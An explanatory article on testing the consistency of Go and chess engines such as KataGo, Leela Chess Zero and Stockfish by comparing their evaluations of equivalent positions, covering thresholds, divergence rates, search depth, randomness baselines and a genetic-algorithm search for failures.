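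A program failed the value test if its win rate was within 0.15 of the judge's in the original position but at least 0.5 away in the altered one. By the triangle inequality, the program's two win rates must then differ by at least 0.5 - 0.1 - 0.15 = 0.25. Each failure is therefore a divergence of at least 0.5 in expected score, provided that the positions really are equivalent. A program failed the move test if it chose a sound move in the original position but a move that lowered the win rate by at least 0.5 in the altered one. The test also required that the original move was still good after the change and that the new move would have been bad before it, to avoid penalising a program for switching between two good moves.

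Each game had an average of about 600,000 altered positions, too many to check with an 800-simulation search. The researchers therefore first compared the program's win rate in the altered position with the judge's win rate in the original. A failure requires these to differ by at least 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4, so this check removed more than 99% of the candidates before the judge examined them.

They tested the networks of four Go programs, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, without search, using 99 games between programs, between professionals, and between programs and professionals. They tried one stone first and added a second only if the first caused no failure. With up to two stones, they found a value failure in 98% to 100% of games and a move failure in 92% to 97%. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four, yet its value network was easier to mislead than those of Leela Zero and ELF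 OpenGo.

Search made failures harder to find. The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which Lan and colleagues found at least one failure by KataGo.

| Simulations per position | Value failure, one stone | Value failure, up to two stones | Move failure, one stone | Move failure, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
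| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves at 50 simulations, but its results list 68% for moves and 58% for values. Both figures are percentages of games, not of positions on which KataGo failed. In the two-stone move test at 50 simulations, the researchers used KataGo to evaluate an average of about 89,500 positions per game, and one failure was enough to count the game. These percentages therefore can't be compared with a divergence rate from randomly chosen pairs.

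The stones themselves explain only part of the effect. An added stone also becomes the most recent move in the game record, and Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied heavily on which move was most recent. In the example above, KataGo's network found E1 without search when the record showed a real move, White's stone at E3, as the last one before the added stones. Averaging the network's move probabilities over two move orders reduced the one-stone failures from 84% to 58% of games, and the two-stone failures from 100% to 89%.

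These results are for programs from 2022 running at most 50 simulations. Lan and colleagues argued that programs of this type were already superhuman with that much search, but the drop between 25 and 50 simulations makes it unclear how often the method would succeed against a longer search. They also had no way to steer a real game towards the positions they found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained an opponent to beat KataGo over whole games. Lan and colleagues objected that this opponent's early wins depended on a scoring rule that counted dead stones that had not yet been captured. The later cyclic exploit was a separate attack, also found by playing against the program rather than by comparing equivalent positions.

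### Strict and loose relations

A strict relation follows from the rules, so every violation is an error. Fluri and colleagues call this property soundness, which is why they mainly use strict relations. However, strict relations are less complete because they cover fewer kinds of position and miss errors that a looser relation would find. In Fluri and colleagues' tests of Leela, divergences above 0.1 appeared after 2.6% of recommended moves but only 0.4% of forced ones. Some of that gap may come from the extra search and the shrinking uncertainty, so it does not measure how many more errors the looser relation found.

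A higher threshold can make a loose relation stricter. With 70 plies left, shrinking uncertainty might explain a change of 0.01 after a recommended move, but it is unlikely to explain a change of 0.5. The higher threshold also discards smaller errors along with the false alarms. It does not help with the better-piece relation in Saavedra's position, where even a perfect program's evaluations differ by 1.

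Otherwise, someone has to check each violation individually. Fluri and colleagues expect these checks to become more necessary as programs improve and strict tests find fewer errors, and they suggest having people or trustworthy models do them. The checking can be difficult. In the Go study, Lan and colleagues gave 100 of their examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases and accepted the rest after longer discussion. The players found it harder to judge the moves. They could identify every losing move chosen by a network alone, but only 70% of those chosen with search, because search had already removed the most obvious mistakes.

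## From pairs of evaluations to a divergence rate

A divergence rate is the share of tested pairs whose two evaluations differ by more than a stated threshold. The rate depends heavily on the tester's choices. Martin and colleagues obtained rates of 31% and 10% for the colour swap from the same set of Stockfish evaluations by changing only the threshold.

### The procedure

1. Sample source positions from a defined population. Fluri and colleagues, for example, took positions from master games after move 15, with more than five pieces besides kings and pawns.
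2. Transform each position with a change that is valid for it, including its rights, counters and history.
3. Check that both positions are legal. Stockfish assumes that its input is a correct FEN and may crash if it is not. Martin and colleagues found random positions in which both kings were in check, and Stockfish either crashed or evaluated them anyway.
4. Evaluate both positions with the same version, settings and search limit. The limit should be a number of nodes or a depth, because the amount of search that fits into a second depends on what else the computer is doing.
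5. State both evaluations from the same side. To find out which side the software uses, evaluate a position in which White is far ahead, once with each player to move. If the sign changes, the numbers are for the player to move.
6. Calculate the divergence.
7. Count the pair as a violation if the divergence exceeds the threshold, then divide the number of violations by the number of pairs. Count crashes and missing answers separately.
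8. Report the whole distribution, or at least the rates at several thresholds, the median and the largest divergence.

The last step matters because the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. When Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1, evaluations diverged by more than 0.05 in expected score for 25.6% of recommended moves and 7.5% of rotated or reflected positions. For divergences above 0.5, the rates were 1.1% and 1.8%, so rotations and reflections had the higher rate.

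### Centipawns and expected scores

A difference in centipawns matters more in some positions than in others. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the weaker side can usually hold a position when one pawn behind but not when two behind, whereas going from ten pawns behind to eleven makes no difference. Fluri and colleagues point out that +200 and -200 centipawns are as far apart as +200 and +600, although the first pair indicates a likely win and a likely loss, and the second indicates two likely wins. They therefore converted Stockfish's evaluations to expected scores.

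Stockfish's developers fit a curve for this conversion to the results of games between recent versions. They updated it on 1 September 2026, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the new parameters. For a typical middle-game amount of material, the probability of winning is roughly

w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 - x) / 0.2)),

where x is the evaluation in pawns. The probability of losing is w(-x), so the expected score is w(x) - w(-x). This gives 0.075 at +0.50 and 0.924 at +1.50, a divergence of 0.85. At +10 and +11, the expected score is 1.00 both times, and the divergence is practically zero.

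Expected scores have the opposite weakness, because they shrink differences between nearly level positions. On the same curve, going from 0 to +0.30 raises the expected score by only 0.03. Yet one of four titled players interviewed by Martin and colleagues said that +0.3 could be significant in a quiet opening, though another answer was that even a loss of 500 centipawns could be acceptable in a chaotic position. A tester interested in opening preparation may therefore prefer centipawns, as long as won positions are left out.

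Forced wins are also hard to compare in centipawns. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, which the tester must convert to an evaluation. Since version 16, it has also reported about 200 pawns when its search reaches a position that the tablebases list as won. If it reports this for one position and +8.00 for its mirror image, the divergence is about 192 pawns, even though both evaluations mean White is winning.

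A few pairs with very large differences can dominate an average. For random positions and their colour swaps at a depth of 20 plies, Martin and colleagues report a mean difference of 3.66, apparently in pawns, and a median of 0. In more than 3% of random pairs, the evaluations differed by 100 or more, always because Stockfish had found a mate in only one of the two positions. Those pairs alone contribute at least 3 to the mean.

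The centipawn scale also changes between versions. An evaluation that Stockfish showed as 78 centipawns before the September 2026 update appears as about 100 after it, although the search and the moves are the same. A pair that differed by 20 centipawns before the update now differs by about 26, so it fails a threshold of 25. Expected scores shifted as well, because the developers refitted the curve used to calculate them. To compare versions across the update, the tester should divide the older centipawn values by 0.78, then use the same curve to calculate expected scores for both versions.

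### Wins, draws and losses

Leela and Stockfish can both print the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in thousandths. One line of Leela's output in LCZero's article contains `wdl 395 324 281`, which gives an expected score q of 0.395 - 0.281 = 0.114 and a draw probability d of 0.324.

A tester who has only q and d can recover the win probability w. If l is the probability of a loss, then w - l = q and w + d + l = 1. Adding the two equations gives 2w + d = q + 1, so

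w = (q + 1 - d) / 2.

Here the win probability is (0.114 + 1 - 0.324) / 2 = 0.395, as printed. Fluri and colleagues use this formula for the positions they illustrate because a win probability is easier to interpret, but they calculate divergences from the expected score, q, which can change when the win probability does not. If a program gives 40% wins, 20% draws and 40% losses for one position, and 40% wins, 60% draws and no losses for its mirror image, the win probability stays the same, but the expected score rises from 0 to 0.40.

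Two evaluations can also disagree when their expected scores match. A sharp position with 45% wins, 10% draws and 45% losses has an expected score of 0, and so does a dead draw. LCZero's article shows two drawn games from a computer championship final. In one, Leela's draw probability stayed below 0.5 until move 50, while Stockfish had shown 0.0 since move 22. In the other, Leela rated a draw as likely from early on. If a program judged a position to be sharp but balanced and its mirror image to be a dead draw, the divergence in q would be 0, and the tester would have to compare the draw probabilities to notice the disagreement.

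Two programs' divergence rates are not necessarily comparable, even when their evaluations are on the same scale. Fluri and colleagues note that Leela gives an expected score of exactly 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced mate, whereas Stockfish does so once a win or loss is likely enough. This spreads Stockfish's scores further apart and inflates its divergences.

### Choosing a threshold

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez and colleagues kept centipawns but used two thresholds. For evaluations x and y, stated from the same side, a pair passes if

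|x - y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ or |x - y| ≤ ε.

The relative threshold δ allows large differences between large evaluations, and the absolute threshold ε allows small differences near zero. Martin and colleagues describe δ = 0.25 and ε = 25 centipawns as medium values. With these thresholds, evaluations of 50 and 150 fail because their relative difference is 100/200 = 0.5 and their absolute difference is 100. Evaluations of 1000 and 1100 also differ by 100, but they pass because their relative difference is 100/2100, or about 0.05.

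The absolute threshold is necessary because the relative difference is 1, its maximum, whenever the evaluations have opposite signs or exactly one of them is zero. Without the absolute threshold, a pair of evaluations such as -1 and 1 would fail. If both are zero, the fraction is undefined, and the tester's code should count the pair as a pass.

The table applies these thresholds to six pairs and compares the results with divergences in expected score, calculated from the 2026 curve.

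| Evaluations (centipawns) | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Result | Divergence in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -10 and 10 | 20 | 1.00 | Pass | 0.01 |
| 0 and 30 | 30 | 1.00 | Fail | 0.03 |
| 50 and 150 | 100 | 0.50 | Fail | 0.85 |
| 90 and 150 | 60 | 0.25 | Pass | 0.55 |
| 300 and 500 | 200 | 0.25 | Pass | 0.00 |
| 1000 and 1100 | 100 | 0.05 | Pass | 0.00 |

The double threshold handles won positions well, but it fails a pair whose expected scores differ by 0.03 and passes one whose expected scores differ by 0.55. With δ = 0.25, two evaluations with the same sign pass whenever the larger is at most 5/3 of the smaller, even if one indicates a probable draw and the other a probable win. The figures in the last column would have been different for Stockfish 15, which Méndez and colleagues tested, because it used an older centipawn scale. The relative threshold would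 still not have accounted for where on the scale wins become likely.

Small changes in the evaluations can move pairs across a threshold. Méndez and colleagues reported four colour-swap violations at δ = 0.25 and ε = 25 in the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match between Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi. Martin and colleagues repeated the test with Stockfish 15 and found one violation, although their evaluations were very close to the originals. They suggest that a different build and platform may explain such discrepancies. The rates over the whole dataset barely changed, so this sensitivity matters most when the sample is small.

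A threshold should also be larger than any difference that rounding could cause. Fluri and colleagues found that language models often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%, so rounding alone can cause a difference of up to 0.05. The tester should fix the main threshold before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that makes the program look good or bad.

### What else moves the rate

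Some tests transform each position several times and keep only the largest difference. Fluri and colleagues did this with seven rotations and reflections. A position then counts as a violation if any of its comparisons fails. If 1% of single comparisons fail, the share of positions that count as violations lies between 1%, when the same positions fail every time, and 7%, when no position fails more than once.

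In tests of Leela, 6.1% of the rotated and reflected positions had a divergence above 0.1, compared with 0.07% for colour swaps. If each transformed position was compared only with its original, the rate for a single comparison was at least 6.1% / 7, or about 0.9%, which is still more than ten times the colour-swap rate. But the artificial positions used for the rotations had only four pieces a side, so the remaining gap may come from the positions rather than the transformation.

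Martin and colleagues measured the effect of the positions more directly by keeping only the real-game positions from the original dataset, still at a depth of 10. Stockfish's colour-swap rate fell from about 10% to about 1% at the loosest thresholds but rose at the tightest, because the real positions produced fewer large divergences and more small ones.

The divergence rate also depends on how much the program searches. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 after 32.9% of recommended moves when it searched a single node, and after 0.5% when it searched 3,200. The result for an individual pair can switch back and forth as the depth increases. The colour swap from Carlsen's game passes the medium thresholds at a depth of 19, fails at 20 and passes again at 21. Leela uses far more computation on each node than Stockfish does, so equal node counts do not give them equal search budgets.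 Fluri and colleagues instead matched the programs by playing strength, and Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes to play as well as Leela with 400.

Information left over from one search can affect the next. Chess programs store results for positions they have already searched in a transposition table, and they use statistics on which moves have worked well to decide which moves to try first. In a forced-move test, the first search has already examined the second position, so stored results can make the two evaluations agree more than they would if the searches were independent. After a colour swap, few stored positions will match, but the move statistics can still change the order in which the second search tries moves.

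Most chess programs communicate through a protocol called UCI, whose `ucinewgame` command announces a new game. Stockfish has cleared its transposition table on this command since 2012 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20120630-0700*), but the protocol does not require this. In *Using UCI to get deterministic output from engine*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one contributor recommends closing and reopening the program between searches as the only sure way to clear the table. The chess programmer H. G. Muller agrees that the command may not clear anything.

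Testers who use python-chess must request the reset by passing a different `game` object from the previous one, because the library announces a new game only then, according to its *UCI/XBoard engine communication* page. Testers can check for leftover state by running some pairs in both orders. If an evaluation depends on which position came first, the program has kept something from the earlier search.

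### Separating randomness from inconsistency

Some programs give different answers to the same input. A search that uses several processor threads can do this because small differences in timing change which thread finishes first. Language models can do it because they usually choose their words partly at random. For such programs, a divergence between equivalent positions may have nothing to do with the transformation.

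To measure this effect, the tester runs the same input repeatedly and calculates a violation rate from the repeats. For a deterministic program, this baseline is zero. Martin and colleagues repeated their tests with Stockfish on a single thread and got identical results. Fluri and colleagues also used one thread for Leela and switched off most parallel processing. Their graphics processors still introduced a little randomness, which they judged negligible.

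The baseline was larger when Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo to forecast events. They worded each question in four ways and counted a violation if the highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 0.2. This happened for 30.8% of questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When they repeated one wording four times, it happened for 6%. Subtracting this 6% baseline leaves about 25 percentage points that randomness alone does not explain.

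The baseline must use the same number of answers as the main test, because the gap between the highest and lowest of four random answers tends to be larger than the gap between two. A baseline from two repeats would have been too low. Subtracting the baseline also doesn't show which individual violations were due to chance. To identify those, the tester can evaluate each position several times and compare the averages.

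Suppose a program treats equivalent positions alike, but each of its expected scores has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2 ≈ 0.14, and about 7.7% of pairs exceed a threshold of 0.25. If the tester averages four scores for each position, the standard deviation of the difference halves to 0.07, and only about 0.04% of pairs exceed the threshold. If the violation rate is still well above that, the excess must have another cause.

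Averaging several answers reduces random error, but someone who asks a program only once gets that error in full. Fluri and colleagues therefore consider it fair to count randomness as inconsistency when people rely on a model for important decisions. Reporting the baseline next to the raw rate lets readers judge the program with or without random error.

### When violations are rare

None of the 400,000 colour swaps that Fluri and colleagues tested changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.75. The rate in the sample is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If it is p, the probability that N independent pairs all pass is (1 - p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

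(1 - p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3.0. For 400,000 pairs, the bound is 3/400,000 = 0.00075%, or one pair in about 133,000. At that rate, ten million positions would still contain about 75 violations.

Small counts are nearly as uncertain. Four violations in 400,000 pairs give a rate of 0.001%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0003% to 0.0026%. If a second program had eight violations in a separate sample of the same size, that would be weak evidence that it was less consistent, because two equally consistent programs would split twelve violations at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

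These calculations assume the pairs are independent, but neighbouring positions from one game are often nearly identical and may fail together. Suppose 400,000 positions came from 40,000 games, and all ten positions from each game passed or failed together. The sample would contain only 40,000 independent observations, and the upper bound would be ten times higher, at 0.0075%. Taking one position from each game avoids the problem.

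The bound also applies only to positions like those in the sample. Finding no violations in middle-game positions from master games does not bound the violation rate in endgames, or in positions that someone has deliberately searched for. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation to find very rare violations. If one pair in a million fails, a tester needs about three million pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Fluri and colleagues' experiments with Leela already took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor.

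## Leela Chess Zero: random sampling and directed search

Fluri and colleagues first sampled positions at random to measure how often Leela's evaluations diverge. They then used a genetic algorithm to look for positions where the divergence is large.

### Settings and positions

The tests used version 0.29 of Leela with a network labelled T807785, and each search examined 400 nodes. Leela normally sends positions to the graphics processor in batches to save time. As Leela Chess Zero's primer explains, a search that gathers a batch has to choose some positions before the results of earlier ones are available. Fluri and colleagues therefore set the batch size to one and used a single thread, so that Leela chose each position using the results of all earlier visits. They also switched off an option that ends a search early once no other move can overtake the leading one. These settings make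 Leela slower, but not weaker at a given number of nodes.

For the forced-move, recommended-move and colour-swap tests, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They chose middle games because openings and endgames are already heavily studied. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, each position had to contain either a queen or more than six pieces other than kings and pawns.

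The rotation and reflection tests used 200,000 artificial pawnless boards, on which each player had a king and the same three other pieces. These boards have eight pieces in total, one more than the free tablebases cover, so any capture leads to a position in the tablebases.

### What random sampling found

The table shows how often Leela's expected scores diverged by more than 0.05 and by more than 0.1.

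| Test | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections (largest of seven) | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

Divergences above 0.5 were much rarer, with a rate of no more than 0.09% in any test. An earlier version of the paper by Fluri and colleagues gives slightly different figures: 0.08% for rotations and reflections (about 160 of 200,000 boards), 0.02% for recommended moves, and less than 0.01% for the other two tests.

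At the lower threshold, violations are nearly as common after rotations and reflections as after recommended moves, but more of them are large. About 30% of the violations after rotations and reflections also exceed 0.1, compared with 13% after recommended moves. The extra ply of search and the shrinking uncertainty about the result can cause small differences after recommended moves, but not after rotations or reflections.

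In one failure that Fluri and colleagues illustrate, rotating the board changes Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%. The divergence in expected score also depends on how Leela's estimates split the remaining probability between draws and losses. If all of it went to draws, the expected scores were 0.01 and 0.71, a divergence of 0.70. If all of it went to losses, they were -0.98 and 0.42, a divergence of 1.40.

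Another illustrated failure, the Re8 blunder described earlier, has a more direct practical consequence, because Leela would have chosen a losing move.

### How a search can miss a move on only one board

A rotated board can receive a very different evaluation if the policy gives a strong move a high probability in one orientation but not in the other. Leela's search uses the policy to choose which moves to try. According to Leela Chess Zero's primer, an untried move gets a provisional value equal to the position's average value minus a penalty. The search tries the move only when the move's policy term makes up for that low value.

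Suppose c = 2 in the selection formula from the first section, and one move has received all the visits so far. This move has an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.6, while an untried winning move has a provisional value of -0.20. If the policy gives the winning move a probability of 0.10, the search tries it after about 11 visits. If the policy gives it only 0.0015 on the rotated board, the search needs about 10,800 visits to reach it. A 400-node search would therefore find the win on one board and miss it on the other.

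These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the published failures. But it explains how a small change in the policy can lead to very different final evaluations, and why a moderate increase in search may not remove the difference.

### Why colour swaps rarely diverge

Colour swaps exceeded the 0.05 threshold about one-fiftieth as often as rotations and reflections did. The different positions may account for part of this gap, but the main reason is probably how Leela presents a position to its network. In *Input planes for neural network*, a thread on the project's mailing list, Balaz (2020) asked whether Leela turns the board around when the other player is to move. One contributor replied that the networks always receive the board from White's perspective. Another explained that when Black is to move, a program using these networks mirrors the board and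 swaps the colours, then converts the resulting move probabilities back.

The Chessprogramming wiki describes Leela's internal board in the same way. The board stores the player's own pieces and the opponent's pieces, rather than white and black pieces, and has a flag to show whether the program has flipped the colours. The network receives the position as 112 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Six grids show the pieces of the player to move, one for each type of piece, another six show the opponent's pieces, and one records repetitions. The current position and the seven before it each have these 13 grids, which makes 104. The other eight grids hold information such as castling rights.

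If White is to move and has a knight on f3, the colour swap produces a position with Black to move and a black knight on f6. Before passing this position to the network, Leela exchanges the colours and reflects the ranks, which puts the knight back on f3 as a piece of the player to move. This undoes the tester's colour swap, so the network receives the same arrangement of pieces for both positions.

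The low colour-swap rate is therefore little evidence of what the network has learned, since even a network with random weights would give consistent outputs for identical inputs. Leela does not convert rotated or left-right reflected boards into identical inputs, so those tests do depend on whether the network has learned to treat equivalent boards alike.

About 280 of the 400,000 colour-swapped pairs differed by more than 0.1, even though the conversion should give both positions identical inputs and therefore nearly identical searches. One possible cause is an input that records whose turn it is. AlphaZero's network has one, and Leela Chess Zero's input format largely follows AlphaZero's, according to the project. A colour swap would change this input, although the encoded piece positions would stay the same. The network's output might then shift slightly, and the search could magnify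 the difference.

However, Leela networks may not all use the same inputs. According to the documentation of Lc0 (short for Leela Chess Zero), the file containing a network's weights also defines what the 112 grids contain. The explanation above would apply to T807785 only if its format includes the turn. Randomness in the graphics processor is another possible cause, although Fluri and colleagues judged its effect negligible.

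### More search

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test with different node counts. From 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of divergences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope between two measurements is

slope = log(r₂ / r₁) / log(N₂ / N₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the violation rates at N₁ and N₂ nodes. For the lower threshold, this gives log(6.5 / 19.5) / log(8) = -0.53. For the higher one, it gives log(0.5 / 2.6) / log(8) = -0.79.

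At the lower threshold, the slope of -0.53 means that doubling the nodes removes about 31% of the violations, because 2^-0.53 is 0.69. At the higher threshold, where the slope is -0.79, doubling removes about 42%. Halving the violations takes about 3.7 times as many nodes at the lower threshold and 2.4 times as many at the higher one. This agrees with a remark in the earlier version of the paper that going from 400 to 1,600 nodes only halved the number of failures.

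These slopes are unreliable far beyond the measured node counts. Between one node and 400, the share above 0.1 fell from 32.9% to 2.6%, a slope of only -0.42, so the points do not lie on a straight line. If the slope of -0.53 continued, Leela would need about 110,000 nodes to bring the share above 0.05 down to 1%. The slopes also combine two kinds of improvement, because with more nodes Leela may both recommend a better move and evaluate the positions more accurately. Since the recommended move can change, the test does not compare exactly the same pairs at each node count.

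More search helped less with rotations and reflections. In a sample of 50,000 boards at 1,600 nodes, Fluri and colleagues found divergences above 0.05 on 15.0% of boards and above 0.1 on 3.8%. The slopes between 400 and 1,600 nodes are about -0.21 and -0.34, respectively. One explanation may be that many of these failures came from moves to which the policy gave very low probabilities, since the search might need thousands of visits to try such a move even once.

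### Playing strength at 400 nodes

The study was meant to show that a superhuman program can make errors that people can recognise. In an online discussion of the paper, one chess player objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman when it searches only 400 to 1,600 nodes, and said that it might play only like a strong amateur or a grandmaster in that range. The player argued that Leela becomes precise only as it examines more nodes, and that it does not accurately evaluate moves it does not seriously consider.

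The authors replied with estimates from tests by Marco Meloni, who put a 2021 version of Leela at about 3,000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. The highest human rating ever is Carlsen's 2,882. Leela contributors had also told the authors that newer versions are probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange with one of the authors, the critic agreed that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes, but probably not with one.

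Leela is still strong with a single node. The paper mentions a Lichess bot that plays this way and ranks among the top 0.1% of players. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, who studied whether Leela's network considers future moves, give a Lichess rating above 2,600 for the network playing without search. That is well above most human players but does not establish superhuman strength. The rate of 32.9% at one node therefore helps measure the effect of search, but it is not evidence about superhuman programs.

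The critic also reported that some published failures disappeared with more search. In one mirrored pair, the critic's copy of Leela found the winning rook move in both positions after about 12,000 nodes, or a few seconds of search. It also rejected another published move, Bf4, after a slightly longer search. The critic's version of Leela was similar but not identical to the one tested in the paper. The authors accepted that a failing pair may not fail in another version. They recalled preliminary checks that suggested the overall results would be similar, but they had not run a proper experiment.

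These observations are a reason to let Leela search longer when checking a particular evaluation, but they do not make the original evaluations correct. A program can beat every human with 400 nodes and still misjudge individual positions at that setting, as the study set out to show.

The artificial boards are a more serious limitation. The critic pointed out that Leela learned from games, where pawnless positions of this kind hardly ever occur. Elo ratings also come from games, so they are weak evidence of how well Leela plays on such boards. The positions from master games therefore better support the claim that a superhuman program makes these errors, though large divergences were rarer in them. The comparison of node counts for recommended moves used only the master-game positions.

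### Directed search with a genetic algorithm

To find rare failures with less computation, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising boards it has found and varies them in the hope of finding worse failures. The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to the inside of the network. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless boards and repeats four steps:

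1. **Fitness.** Leela evaluates each board and its rotation by 180°. The divergence between the two evaluations is the board's fitness, so the least consistent boards have the highest fitness.
2. **Selection.** The algorithm holds tournaments among boards drawn at random from the population. Each tournament involves 10% of the population, or 100 boards, and the fittest board wins a place among the parents of the next generation.
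3. **Crossover.** The algorithm pairs the selected boards at random and exchanges some of their pieces.
4. **Mutation.** It makes a small random change to each of the resulting boards.

For example, a board with a divergence of 0.20 might pass selection, and mutation might then move one of its pieces. If this change raises the divergence to 0.35, the new board is more likely to pass the next selection, and its descendants may have even higher divergences. If it lowers the divergence to 0.02, the board will probably disappear from the population.

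Each run lasted 20 generations unless it met an early-stopping condition. The algorithm then restarted with new random boards, until it had analysed 50,000 boards in total. The table compares three repetitions of this experiment with random sampling of the same number of boards, all at 1,600 nodes.

| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
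| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, first experiment | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic algorithm, second experiment | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, third experiment | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small divergences than random sampling but more large ones. In the three experiments, it found about 9, 20 and 8 times as many divergences above 0.75. These factors are imprecise because random sampling found only about five such boards (0.01% of 50,000) in each experiment, compared with about 45, 100 and 40 for the genetic algorithm.

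Random sampling compared each board with its seven rotations and reflections and kept the largest divergence, while the genetic algorithm used only the 180° rotation. Random sampling therefore had seven chances per board to find a violation, which probably explains why it found more small violations.

Random sampling also needed more computation. Evaluating a board and its seven transformed versions takes eight searches, while the genetic algorithm needs two, so 50,000 boards require 400,000 searches with random sampling and 100,000 with the genetic algorithm. The first genetic experiment found divergences above 0.75 about nine times as often as random sampling per board, and about 36 times as often per search.

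Fluri and colleagues claimed in the earlier version of their paper and in their online announcement that the genetic algorithm found up to 40 times as many failures as random sampling. This figure compares rates of 0.4% and 0.01% for divergences above 0.5. In the later version, the genetic algorithm's results hardly changed, but the rates for random sampling were four to five times as high. For example, the rate of divergences above 0.05 rose from 3.7% to 15.0%.

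The most likely explanation is that the earlier comparison used only one symmetry for random sampling as well. With all seven symmetries, the earlier version reports divergences above 0.05 on 19.1% of boards at 400 nodes. A fall to 3.7% at 1,600 nodes would be much steeper than the effect of search on recommended moves, but it would be unsurprising if the 3.7% covered only one symmetry. In that case, the factor of 40 is the fairer measure of what the genetic algorithm adds, because both methods would have been used to find the same kind of failure with the same number of searches. That factor still depends on about five boards from random sampling.

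The genetic algorithm's percentages do not estimate how often Leela fails on ordinary boards, because the algorithm searches for boards on which Leela fails. The failures are also not independent. Boards descended from the same parent can share most of their pieces, so 100 large divergences may be variations on a few arrangements. A developer correcting these errors would have to group similar boards before counting the different weaknesses found.

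## Stockfish: reported faults and the replication

Méndez and colleagues treated the divergences they found in Stockfish 15 as issues to correct, while Martin and colleagues considered them a normal feature of its search. Which description fits better depends on what causes the divergences and how many remain in deeper searches.

### The original study

Méndez and colleagues tested five relations. Three were symmetries: the left-right mirror, the colour swap, and the flip about the a1-h8 diagonal for boards without pawns. The fourth replaced a piece with a stronger one, and the fifth checked whether the evaluation stayed about the same after Stockfish's recommended move. They used randomly generated positions, endgames, checkmate problems and about 600 positions from real games, and Stockfish searched each to a depth of 10 plies.

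Méndez and colleagues found that Stockfish deviated from every relation. They suspected that this happened because it explored the moves in a different order on the transformed board, but said they had no concrete evidence. They also tested three other programs, Komodo, Houdini and Gull, to show that their tool had wider uses.

Martin and colleagues first reran the original code with the same settings. They counted 30.93% of colour-swapped pairs as violations at the tightest thresholds (10 centipawns and a relative difference of 0.05) and 10.48% at the loosest (100 centipawns and 0.5). These percentages were very similar to those in the original study, so its measurements were reproducible.

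### Deeper searches, real games and a newer version

Martin and colleagues doubted that a depth of 10 plies was a fair test, since it covers only five moves by each player. All four titled players they interviewed said it was too shallow for any purpose. One called 30 plies the minimum for preparing games, and another said the analysis on chess.com used a depth of 18.

A deeper search did not reduce violations overall on the original data. At depths of 15 and 20, the colour-swap rate rose by about 7 percentage points, averaged over many combinations of thresholds, and the rate for recommended moves rose by about 6. The rates for the left-right mirror and the diagonal flip fell by about 2 points each. Martin and colleagues had expected greater depth to reduce the discrepancies and acknowledged that these results contradicted their hypothesis.

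The checkmate problems may explain part of the increase. A mate in eight moves takes 15 plies, so a 10-ply search will usually miss it on both boards and may give them similar evaluations. A 20-ply search may find the mate on one board and miss it on the other, which produces a huge difference in evaluation. This would fit the results for random positions and their colour swaps, where the median difference fell from 0.10 pawns to 0 between depths 10 and 20, but the mean rose from 3.23 to 3.66.

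By contrast, on the roughly 600 positions from real games in the original dataset, going from depth 10 to depth 20 lowered the violation rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points for colour swaps and 6.9 for left-right mirrors. Martin and colleagues then collected 21,000 positions from moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 of Lichess games, whose players ranged from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, the left-right mirror violation rate averaged 3.4% across all thresholds. It was close to zero whenever the absolute threshold was above 30 centipawns, so most of the violations were small.

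Many players still have the right to castle at move 10, and the left-right mirror is invalid for those positions. Martin and colleagues excluded castling from a later experiment but do not mention excluding it from this one. If they included such positions, some of the 3.4% may come from pairs that were not equivalent.

Changing the version had less effect. On the original data at depth 10, Stockfish 16 had a colour-swap rate 3.7 points lower than Stockfish 15 and a left-right mirror rate 0.9 points lower. At depth 20, the left-right mirror rate was 5.2 points lower.

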